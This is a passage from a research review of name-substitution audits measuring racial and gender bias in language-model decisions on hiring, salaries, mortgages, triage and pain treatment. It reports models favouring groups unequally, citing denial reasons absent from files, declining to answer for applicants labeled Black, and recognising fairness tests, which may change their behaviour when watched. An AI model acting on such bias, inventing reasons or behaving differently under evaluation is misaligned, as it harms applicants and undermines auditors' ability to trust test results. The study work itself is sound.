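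Five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, estimated salaries while acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert trained in fairness. In both roles, every model gave the man's version a higher average estimate than the woman's, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The expert role did not consistently narrow the gap. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more from model to model than the gender gap did.

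To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues also made mixed versions of 300 résumés, with a man's name line (name, title and pronouns) above the women's phrases or a woman's name line above the men's. The table shows how much the name line and the wording each raised the estimate in the ordinary recruiter's role, as a percentage of the average for the women's versions. The asterisk marks an effect that could be due to chance.

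| Model | Man's name line | Phrases typical of men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior role, the phrases still raised every model's estimate, but the name line had a reliable effect only for Llama. The name alone may have a smaller effect than these figures suggest, since "Mr." and "he/him" state the applicant's sex outright. Some of the phrases may also be relevant to pay, since a "technical lead" might reasonably earn more than a "people manager" with an otherwise identical résumé.

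The split helps reconcile this study with the audits that found an advantage for women. GPT-4o mini favored women's names in Gao and colleagues' test of interview decisions. In the salary test, it favored men because of the phrases, while its response to the name line slightly favored women. Hiding names from this model would leave the men's advantage in place wherever men and women describe themselves in different words.

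### Summaries that pass on the effect of a name

Some hiring systems use one model to summarize each résumé and a second model or a person to judge the applicant. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined how an applicant's name affects this process. They built 1,073 résumés from the US government's standard descriptions of occupations and paired them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups. Four models wrote 982,656 four-sentence summaries. The first three sentences were meant to report facts from the résumé, and the last to explain how well the applicant suited the job.

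The name had little effect on the summaries' factual sentences or on their average length or tone. Large differences were rare and occurred mostly in a summary's last sentence. In one example, Llama summarized the same applicant for chief executive under two names. It credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" when the name was an Asian woman's, but listed "staff management", as though the applicant had already done it, when the name was a Black man's. GPT-4o mini's wording was the least sensitive to names.

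Two models then judged 5,000 sets of eight summaries written by Google's Gemma, rating each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They also judged the original résumés for comparison. The "flip rate" in the table below is the chance that switching between two of the eight names moves an applicant across a pass mark of 6. If k of the eight versions pass, k(8 − k) of the 28 pairs of names give different results. For example, if two versions pass, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, or 43%.

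| Judge | Text judged | Average gap between highest and lowest of eight scores | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Last sentence only | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Last sentence only | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
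| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the judges read the résumés. These differences nearly disappeared when the judges read only the last sentence of each summary, but an individual applicant's score depended more on the name. An audit that compared group averages would therefore pass the system. Scores based on the whole summaries were about as stable overall as those based on the résumés, because the factual sentences made them more stable. But among the 10% of sets whose last sentences varied most in how active they made the applicant sound, 15.2% had a gap of at least 2 points when the judges read the whole summaries, compared with 7.2% when they read the résumés.

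The summaries almost never contained the applicant's name, so the judges reacted to wording that had changed with the name. Hiding names from the final decision-maker does not remove an effect already in the summary. What the summarizing model remembers about a person could affect the summary in the same way. If the model associated Pellinger with her accounting guide, it might call her "authoritative" without mentioning the guide, and the reader could not tell where the word came from.

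It is less clear how much of the instability comes from the names' group associations. Between 72% and 88% of the cases in which a new name produced an unusually large change in wording also changed unusually when the model repeated the task with the same name, so for most of these files the output was unstable even without a name change. Nghiem and colleagues also found that large changes were less common between two names from the same racial group, and conclude that the contrast between groups drives the effect. However, the man's and woman's names within each group shared a surname, while names from different groups differed in both first name and surname, so the larger changes could partly reflect the larger edit.

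### Whether human reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Employers often answer concerns about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people in the United States. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Names and affiliations, such as a post in a Black student union, indicated each candidate's race.

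The recommendations came from a simulated AI system whose bias the researchers controlled. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants showed no significant preference by race. For well-paid jobs, the estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates was 90% when the system recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the system's bias was milder and based on the biases of real embedding models, participants favored White candidates about as often as the system did.

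Some participants said afterward that the recommendations were poor, but their choices still shifted toward the recommendations. When participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the task, their choices moved about 13 points away from common stereotypes, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The design made the system's recommendations easy to accept, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants lost nothing by following the advice. In the most biased versions, anyone who chose both recommended candidates automatically chose a majority from the favored group. The participants were recruited online, and many had little hiring experience. Professional recruiters with more time and a legal duty to treat applicants equally might resist the recommendations more.

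Even so, names were most likely to matter in the model audits when candidates were similar, and a reviewer who sees one shortlist cannot see how the software would have ranked the same people under other names. A recommendation based on remembered knowledge would be even harder to catch, because a bias toward a group may show up as a pattern across many shortlists, while a model's false information about Pellinger might affect only hers.

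## Name-substitution audits of lending, medical and legal decisions

Loan applications and medical records usually contain more figures than a CV, so a name might have less influence on how a model judges them. Outside hiring, some researchers test a name's influence by changing only the name, while others state the person's race or sex outright or describe the neighborhood. A label such as "Race: Black" is a clearer signal than a name, but it may make a model more cautious, because developers train models to respond carefully to such labels.

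### A mortgage experiment from 2024

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, one for every combination of three credit scores and two races. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to approve each version and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%. The main experiment stated the applicant's race outright. A second experiment instead used names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as White. A third gave the applicant's city, either the one with the highest share of Black residents in the state or the one with the lowest.

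The analysis compared versions of the same loan:

outcome = β_C × (credit score) + β_B × (Black) + (a constant for each loan)

The variable "Black" is 1 or 0, and credit score is measured in standard deviations of 61 points. A credit score drop of 61 × |β_B / β_C| points would therefore do as much harm as the racial signal. Slides of the same title by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) give the coefficients behind the table below. The asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance.

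| Signal of race | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rate | Equivalent drop in credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | −8.5 points | +0.35 points | About 120 for approval, 30 for the rate |
| Name | −1.3 points | +0.10 points | About 15 for approval, 8 for the rate |
| City | −0.3 points* | +0.06 points | About 6 for the rate |

The name effect was less than a third of the effect of stating race, and it was larger for weaker applications. The approval gap between Black and White names was −1.3 + 1.2z percentage points, where z is the applicant's credit score in standard deviations above the average. A Black-associated name therefore lowered approval by 2.5 points for an applicant one standard deviation below average and by 0.1 points for an applicant one standard deviation above.

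Bowen and colleagues repeated the version that stated each applicant's race on eight models available in April 2024, and all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer, giving usable answers for 74% of applications labeled Black and nearly all of those labeled White.

Bowen and colleagues found no reliable difference in late payment between Black and White borrowers in a sample of 1,000 real loans with traceable payments. Yet stating race raised the suggested interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.43 points, after adjusting for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value. A lender might defend such a gap if Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers with similar finances. The late-payment comparison is imprecise (the margin of error is about 8 percentage points) and covers only approved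 borrowers.

Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%. Bowen and colleagues tested both instructions only with race stated outright. The instructions might do less in the more realistic case where only a name suggests the applicant's race, because a model can easily ignore a line marked "Race" but may not treat its response to a name as bias.

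### Newer lending tests

More recent lending audits that use only names have found little effect. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, using 15 Black-associated and 15 White-associated names. The names did not affect approvals or the model's confidence in them. The main findings also held for Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise found no reliable name effects in lending or medical triage.

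The names did change the models' internal numbers, however. Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference between these numbers for Black-named and White-named applications, multiplied it by between 5 and 40, and added it back while the model was reading an application. This could reverse nearly all of a model's decisions, but mainly in one direction, which was opposite for Gemma and Qwen. The result shows that decisions can respond to a greatly exaggerated signal, but not that they respond to names in ordinary use. Prompt wording is a more practical concern. A second model repeatedly reworded the prompt and found versions that made Gemma disadvantage Black-named applicants without asking for biased decisions, so a lender that changes its prompt would need to repeat the audit.

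Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found much larger gaps when they varied the applicant's neighborhood instead of the name. They took real applications that lenders had denied and presented each one twice. One version gave the actual neighborhood's income and percentage of minority residents, and the other gave the figures for a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income. Across 8,373 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B denied the version from the minority neighborhood more often in every state and group, by 12 percentage points on average and by 20.6 for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen and 0.6 for Mistral.

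The models also had to choose reasons for each denial from a standard list. When they denied both versions, they usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighborhood. Mistral did this too, so an audit of its decisions alone would have missed the difference. The finance model cited credit history for 52.6% of denied applications from Black neighborhoods in Georgia and for 45.9% of the same applications with White neighborhoods. The files contained no credit history, so the model had no basis for citing it in either version.

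Instructions against bias worked less reliably in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment than in Bowen and colleagues'. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen to be fair and obey the law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. It also made Qwen cite "Other" more often for minority neighborhoods, a reason so vague that it is hard for an applicant to contest. Agarwal and colleagues note that they did not use the prompt format each model was trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

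### Decisions of many kinds

In 2023 Alex Tamkin and co-authors tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about someone. The prompts stated the person's age. One version also stated the person's race and gender, while another implied them with a name. Claude 2 favored women and non-White people in some settings and disfavored older people. Careful wording of the prompt greatly reduced both effects.

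Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice involving a named person, such as how to negotiate the purchase of a car. Only the name signaled the person's race and gender. Across 42 prompt templates, names associated with racial minorities and women generally led to worse outcomes, and names associated with Black women led to the worst. The gaps largely closed when the prompt supplied a number relevant to the answer. Adding details in words had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gaps.

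*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2B, a small model, on university admissions decisions for invented applicants whose names suggested their race. The model admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, and none of the prompts designed to make it fairer worked. Altering its internal representation of race reduced the bias by 37% to 57%, but that representation could change with the prompt's format, so a correction fitted to one format might fail on another.

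### Hiring, lending and triage in one benchmark

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used the same name-substitution design for hiring, lending and emergency triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care). They wrote 48 profiles without demographic details and gave each one six kinds of name, covering men and women in three racial groups. Three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions under instructions that ranged from deciding directly to simulating a debate between two reviewers. *AgentFairBench* calls the models agents, but each decision was a single response made without tools.

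An early draft of the study contained a mistake that other audits could easily repeat. It compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each kind of name, with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Six random numbers usually spread further than two do. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected ratio is

2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

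The draft found a ratio of about 2.4 and treated it as substantial disparity, although chance alone would have produced nearly all of it.

The published version instead shuffled the group labels within each profile to see how often chance would produce differences between group averages as large as the real ones. It tested 34 cells, each combining a model, a domain and a type of instruction. Differences in four cells, all in hiring, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In each, White men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one of these cells, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, though this is based on only 24 profiles.

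The result does not show that names matter more in hiring than in lending or triage. Hiring had 24 profiles and the other domains had 12 each, and none of the four hiring results was significant with the original 12 profiles. For Claude Haiku, the lending and triage tests had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the model's noise, but only a 48% chance for a shift of 0.5.

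One practitioner from each field reviewed the profiles, which Morla and colleagues had labeled as a clear yes, a clear no or borderline. The reviewers agreed with 21 of 24 labels in hiring, 11 of 12 in lending and 8 of 12 in triage. The clinician rejected three of the "clear no" labels because triage sets an order of priority and does not turn patients away. The benchmark's yes-or-no question about urgent evaluation therefore fits triage poorly, and the null result in triage is weaker evidence than the null result in lending.

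### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, directly compared names with stated identity. They tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some with step-by-step reasoning both on and off. The models judged six short cases of acute pain, and most also judged 50 cases a clinician had written for an earlier study, Q-Pain. Each case appeared with eight different patients, a man and a woman from each of four racial or ethnic groups.

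None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. The table shows the results for the 50 clinician-written cases, combining the versions with names and those with stated identity.

| Outcome | Largest difference from a White man | Differences the data can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 0.17 points | More than about 0.25 points |
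| Share of answers offering an opioid | 10.3 percentage points | More than about 16 percentage points |
| Share of answers recommending the high dose | 9.7 percentage points | More than about 16 percentage points |

The evidence that names and labels made no important difference is therefore good for pain ratings but weaker for opioids. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction, applied to each model and setting separately. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and all favored Black patients. This pattern is consistent with models responding more carefully to an explicit label, but Young and Matthews did not test that explanation.

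The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White men, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. Changing the patient's identity changed the answers only slightly more often than repeating the question did.

A single name can create an apparent group effect. In the six short cases, Gemma rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Most of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

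Other medical audits have found larger effects. According to Young and Matthews's review, changing a patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions in five commercial models. Another triage study found harmful changes when files mentioned homelessness or psychiatric history, but not when race, language or insurance changed. Nearly all the medical audits in the review stated identity outright, and few measured how often a model changed its answer when the file stayed the same.

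### Legal and administrative files

Swapping names is harder in legal files. An asylum claim may depend on the applicant's nationality, religion or ethnicity, so a new name can contradict the rest of the file. The parties to a real court case may also have been in the news. Replacing their names would then change both the group the names suggest and their link to that coverage, and the facts of the ruling might still identify them. To isolate the effect of the group a name suggests, an audit would therefore need invented cases with names that fit each claimant's story.

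Two experiments tested models on decisions similar to legal judgments. The Chilean study that found no consistent advantage for elite surnames included applicants for legal aid, but deciding who should get legal aid is different from judging a case. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and co-authors gave models a defendant's words in either African American English or Standard American English and asked for verdicts and sentences. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. The experiment varied dialect rather than names and gave the models no evidence about the crime, so we can infer little from it about how they would judge a full case file.

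### Whether more evidence reduces the effect of a name

The gaps in the mortgage experiment were smaller for applicants with high credit scores. A high score is more favorable evidence, so fewer decisions were close enough for a name to change the outcome. This result does not show that names matter less when a file contains more evidence, because every application contained the same kinds of information.

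Salinas and colleagues tested the question more directly by adding information to the same request. A relevant number reduced the name's effect, but more words did not reliably do so. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, four models repeated the patient's own pain rating in 61% to 100% of their answers when the case stated it, which left almost no room for the patient's identity to matter. Identity also made no reliable difference when the researchers removed the rating, so the pilot can't show that the number reduced an effect.

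Comparisons between lending studies are less conclusive. Llama 3.1 8B showed no reliable gap in two tests with names, but a large one in Agarwal and colleagues' test with neighborhoods. They acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighborhood because the files lacked credit scores. But the files also stated the percentage of minority residents, and this stronger signal could explain the difference just as well.

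Numbers alone do not prevent bias. GPT-4 Turbo had every applicant's credit score, income and debts, and still recommended higher interest rates when the file stated that an applicant was Black. The bias may depend on how nearly a number determines the answer. An estimate of a car's value nearly determines a reasonable offer, but a lender who knows an applicant's credit score must still choose the interest rate. Ruth Pellinger's CV contains no figure that determines how suitable she is on a scale from 1 to 10. An employer could narrow the model's choice by telling it how many points each qualification earns, although none of these experiments tested such a rule on job applications.

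## Why name audits disagree

Among audits with the same basic design, some have found that models favor Black applicants, some that they favor White applicants, and some that they treat both alike. Two audits usually differ in their models, files, names and questions at once, so comparing their results cannot show which difference explains the disagreement. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that much of the disagreement comes from the form of the question.

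Lukk had 14 models judge invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, requests with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names, and Hispanic and Asian names had smaller advantages. When the same models ranked requests side by side, those with Asian names placed 0.067 positions below those with White names, while there was no reliable difference between Black and White names.

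### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each field from AgentFairBench and paired every profile with each of Lukk's 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered most of the study's 40,726 requests. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four.

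The most informative rankings used sets of four applications that differed in quality, so that no set looked like a test of names. Across all the sets, each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list, so the researchers could estimate the effect of race.

The 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women's names against men's, in three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names raised the rating by 0.047 points (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's estimate of 0.090. The estimate was almost the same in lending (0.045) and close to zero in triage (0.003). Black names lowered the share of applicants shortlisted by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The disguised rankings showed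 no reliable difference either.

The estimate for hiring was positive in four of the five models, so a small rating advantage fits the data at least as well as no advantage.

### How small an effect the study could have missed

A study that is too small can miss a real difference. To check their analysis, Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in the triage rankings and tried to recover them. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Their estimates for planted differences of 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. The analysis would therefore catch a moderate difference in the rankings, but this check does not show that the models registered what the names suggested.

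An equivalence test asks whether the data can exclude a difference of a given size. The researchers choose a margin in advance, then check whether

|d| + 1.645 × SE < margin

where d is the estimated difference and SE its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. For hiring ratings the left side was 0.084, just inside the margin of 0.090 taken from Lukk's result. The rating estimates for lending and triage also exclude an advantage that large.

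The margin for rankings was 0.067 positions, the penalty Lukk found for Asian names. The first 150 hiring sets were too few to exclude a difference that large, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more. The table shows the smallest difference each test could have excluded if its estimate had been zero.

| Disguised rankings | Standard error | Smallest difference it could exclude | Could it exclude 0.067? |
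|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, first 150 sets | 0.090 | 0.148 | No |
| Hiring, all 750 sets | 0.027 | 0.044 | Yes |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.077 | No |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.137 | No |

With all 750 sets, the estimated difference in hiring was 0.008 positions, and the test excluded differences larger than 0.052. In lending and triage, the study could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. The hiring result is also limited, because the equivalence test compared Black names with White ones but took its margin from Lukk's result for Asian names. Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black names.

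Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original aid requests through their five models. Requests with Black names were rated 0.193 points higher, and those with Asian names ranked 0.064 positions lower. Both effects were in the same directions as before, but they could be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether the effects of names differ between hiring and charitable aid.

### Rating, choosing and ranking

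Other studies also found that the result depends on what the model has to produce. According to Lukk's review, the models that Huy Nghiem and co-authors tested in 2024 preferred women when choosing between candidates but suggested lower salaries for them. The gender gap Rozado found almost disappeared when models rated candidates separately.

Comparing candidates directly does not always reveal more bias than scoring them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés containing subtle hints of background, and found larger departures from equal treatment when the models scored and shortlisted candidates than when they compared them directly. Asking the models for reasons tended to increase the bias. The study used a different standard of equal treatment for each format, so the sizes of the departures are not strictly comparable.

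### Order and ties

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049, although the data cannot show reliably which is larger. If an audit listed White names first in half the sets and Black names first in none, order alone would put White names about 0.055 positions ahead, nearly as much as Lukk's penalty.

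Order matters more when candidates are close and the model must choose. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of news articles. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt's layout. Models usually favored whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so the direction of the effect also depended on the layout. Allowing the answer "equal" and asking for a judgment on each criterion reduced these inconsistencies by 44% to 65%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that the preference for early options grows with the number of options.

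Lukk required a strict ranking, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and suggest that forcing an order may have produced part of Lukk's reversal. Lukk's data make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Despite the ban on ties, the models gave equal ranks in 6.8% of the sets where only names suggesting race differed, but in 0.06% of the disguised sets. The ban therefore hardly mattered in the disguised sets, yet the penalty for Asian names was larger there (0.075 positions, against 0.050).

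### Instruction wording

Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their rating and ranking instructions in hiring. Neither detectably changed the gap in ratings between Black and White names. Haozhe An's earlier results, however, varied with the prompt.

Part of the difference may depend on whether the new wording changes the task. Lukk also had models divide $10,000 among people in need. Those whose need came from outside events typically received $165 more than those whose own choices had caused it. The gap rose to $381 when the prompt asked who was "most deserving of support". That experiment concerned reasons for need, not names, but the added phrase gave the models a criterion for dividing the money.

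The rest of the prompt can also affect an audit's results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates varied with the gendered language of the job descriptions. Keita and colleagues note that in Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks's experiments, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context.

### Which names, and how long or rare they are

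Names chosen to signal race may also suggest education or competence. Lukk started from 533 full names that people had rated in an earlier survey. Among those with a clear racial association, he chose the five in each group that came closest to average on perceived competence and diligence. A gap in how a model treats these names is easier to attribute to race. But the selection removes names whose other associations might harm real applicants, so it may understate the disadvantage those applicants face. Two audits can therefore disagree because only one holds perceived competence constant, while the other measures the effect of everything a name conveys.

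This procedure did not match names on rarity or number of tokens, and either may explain part of a measured gap. The study of Chilean surnames included rare names from the majority group, which helps to check for this.

A short list also gives each name a lot of weight, as Greg Baker's did in the study of pain treatment. No single name accounts for Vohra and Ravikiran's findings. They repeated their analysis 40 times, leaving out one name each time, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

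### Unequal files between groups

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly published a false reversal after their first test of a reworded instruction seemed to show Black names scoring 0.32 points lower than White names. To reduce the number of requests, they had tested each of the 12 applications with only ten of the 40 names. They assigned the names in rotation, and because 12 and 40 share a common factor, some applications received more Black names and others more White names. Under the original instruction, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39.

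Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the two instructions on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to −0.01. They also found no effect in a new run that gave every application the same number of names from each group.

Gao and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2023 study by Veldanda and others, which found no detectable bias by race or gender. The study's résumés came from the web and differed in education and experience, which made it hard to isolate the effect of race.

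### Many comparisons

If 36 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. Vohra and Ravikiran's confidence interval for Black names in lending, 0.016 to 0.074 points, implies a p-value of about 0.002. That would look convincing in a single test, but under their correction for multiple tests, a lone result among 36 needs a p-value below about 0.0014.

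An audit that had tested only lending ratings could have reported the same data as evidence of bias in favor of Black borrowers. The correction for multiple comparisons prevents false alarms but also causes audits to miss some small real effects. Testing the lending comparison alone on new files could show whether the effect is real.

### Changes between model generations

Some audits disagree because the models they tested differ. Lukk lists four earlier audits that found penalties for women or minorities, and at least three of them included GPT-3.5, the only model that favored White names in Gao and colleagues' test. Model age does not explain every disagreement, because Johann Gaebler's team and Alejandro Salinas's team reached opposite conclusions about overlapping sets of models.

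A model's settings can matter as much as its version. Vohra and Ravikiran switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. When they switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The test was small and exploratory, but many employers' systems may run with reasoning on.

### When a model recognizes the test

In a transparent audit, a model is given identical applications side by side under names from different groups. Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks in every such set. They also gave equal ranks in every set where the names came from one group and only a hobby or neighborhood differed. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise the same, so a tie was the obvious answer. The equal ranks are therefore little evidence that the models would treat the groups fairly when the applications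 differ.

The models also recognized the audit. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received and asked it to identify the request's likely purpose, either from a list or in its own words. The table shows how often the models called the request a test of fairness or bias.

| Set of four applications | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
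| Identical, names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no racial comparison, yet the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of these sets when the list offered it, so the list evidently suggested the answer. A figure for how often models recognize audits therefore means little without the question used to obtain it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers measure what models write about being tested, while others examine the models' internal numbers. In all six models it studied, those numbers differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

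Recognition and identical applications always occurred together in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, so it cannot show whether recognition caused the ties. Lukk observed a similar pattern with money. When requests differed only in names, nearly all the models split the $10,000 equally, and the average gap between White and other names was $36. In disguised sets, where the requests themselves also differed, the gap was $121. Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities. Some of the increase may be due to chance, because amounts vary more when the requests differ. Lukk also averaged the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so random differences could not cancel out. The study did not include disguised sets with names from a single group, which would have shown how large a gap chance alone produces.

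*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) provides more direct evidence that test-like prompts change models' behavior. Gao and Kreiss gave six models prompts about people with certain physical features and measured how likely each pronoun was. Mentioning gender or adding test-style instructions made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Similar changes to two published bias tests shifted the results and sometimes reversed them. This may be because text resembling a bias test appeared in training alongside more careful answers. Gao and Kreiss do not infer that the models detect that they are being tested.

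### A name and a stated identity

Audits also disagree because they signal the same group in different ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four signals in 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. The signals were a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with the model, and a direct statement such as "User is a Black male".

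The researchers tested three models on the three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two signals of race reliably gave opposite results on whether Black users received more favorable answers. Names usually produced little or no gap, while stated race and dialect often produced one. An audit using only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals about a third of the time.

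One reason is that names are a weak signal of race. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of prompts that stated the user was Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with Black-associated names, depending on the list of names. A name audit may therefore find no gap because the model often did not infer race from the names. Dialect can also signal race, but it changes the wording of the request. OLMo 2 never identified users writing in dialect as Black, yet its answers to them changed more than any other model's, so it may have been responding to the wording rather than to race.

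*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons when the user's message stated the person's identity, but in only one of 24 when a name appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The contrast is due partly to where the information appeared and partly to whether it was a stated identity or a name.

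Both studies were about advice to users, not judgments of applicants, but the mortgage experiment showed the same pattern. The signals that matter for an employer are the ones in its files. Few CVs state the applicant's race, but many mention clubs or languages as well as a name.

### What a reliable verdict needs

An audit that reports bias has to show that the names caused the gap. It should test every file with names from every group, rotate the order of candidates, and measure how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. Sets with names from a single group show how large a gap the design produces by chance. The auditor should also choose the main comparison in advance and check that the result doesn't depend on one name or one way of analyzing the data. For example, Keita and colleagues recalculated the gender gap they found in salaries under 48 combinations of analytical choices,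 and the gap remained.

An audit that reports no bias has to show that it could have found some. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, test whether the data exclude it, and recover planted gaps of about that size. For yes-or-no decisions on paired files, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap g is roughly

N ≈ 7.8 × s / g²

where s is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, s was about 6%. At that rate, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 4,700 pairs, and half a point takes almost 19,000. The formula assumes independent pairs, so thousands of requests built from a dozen profiles provide less evidence than their number suggests.

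Either verdict applies only to the format, prompt, settings and model version that the auditor tested. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) audited CV screening and found small biases, mainly through implicit signals such as names. It recommends testing on real applicant data and repeating the test after every model update. The housing association that scores Ruth Pellinger from 1 to 10 would need an audit of that rating, using its own prompt and files like hers, because a supplier's certificate for a yes-or-no screen would not cover it.

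## Reported cases and lawsuits involving real people

Name audits use invented applicants, but chatbots have made damaging statements about real people, and real applicants have sued companies whose software assesses candidates. In most of the chatbot cases, the only known result was a false or hostile description. A few cases involve a consequential decision, such as a rejected job application or a canceled concert. No one has shown that what a model remembered about a person caused any of these decisions.

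### Accusations from a model's memory

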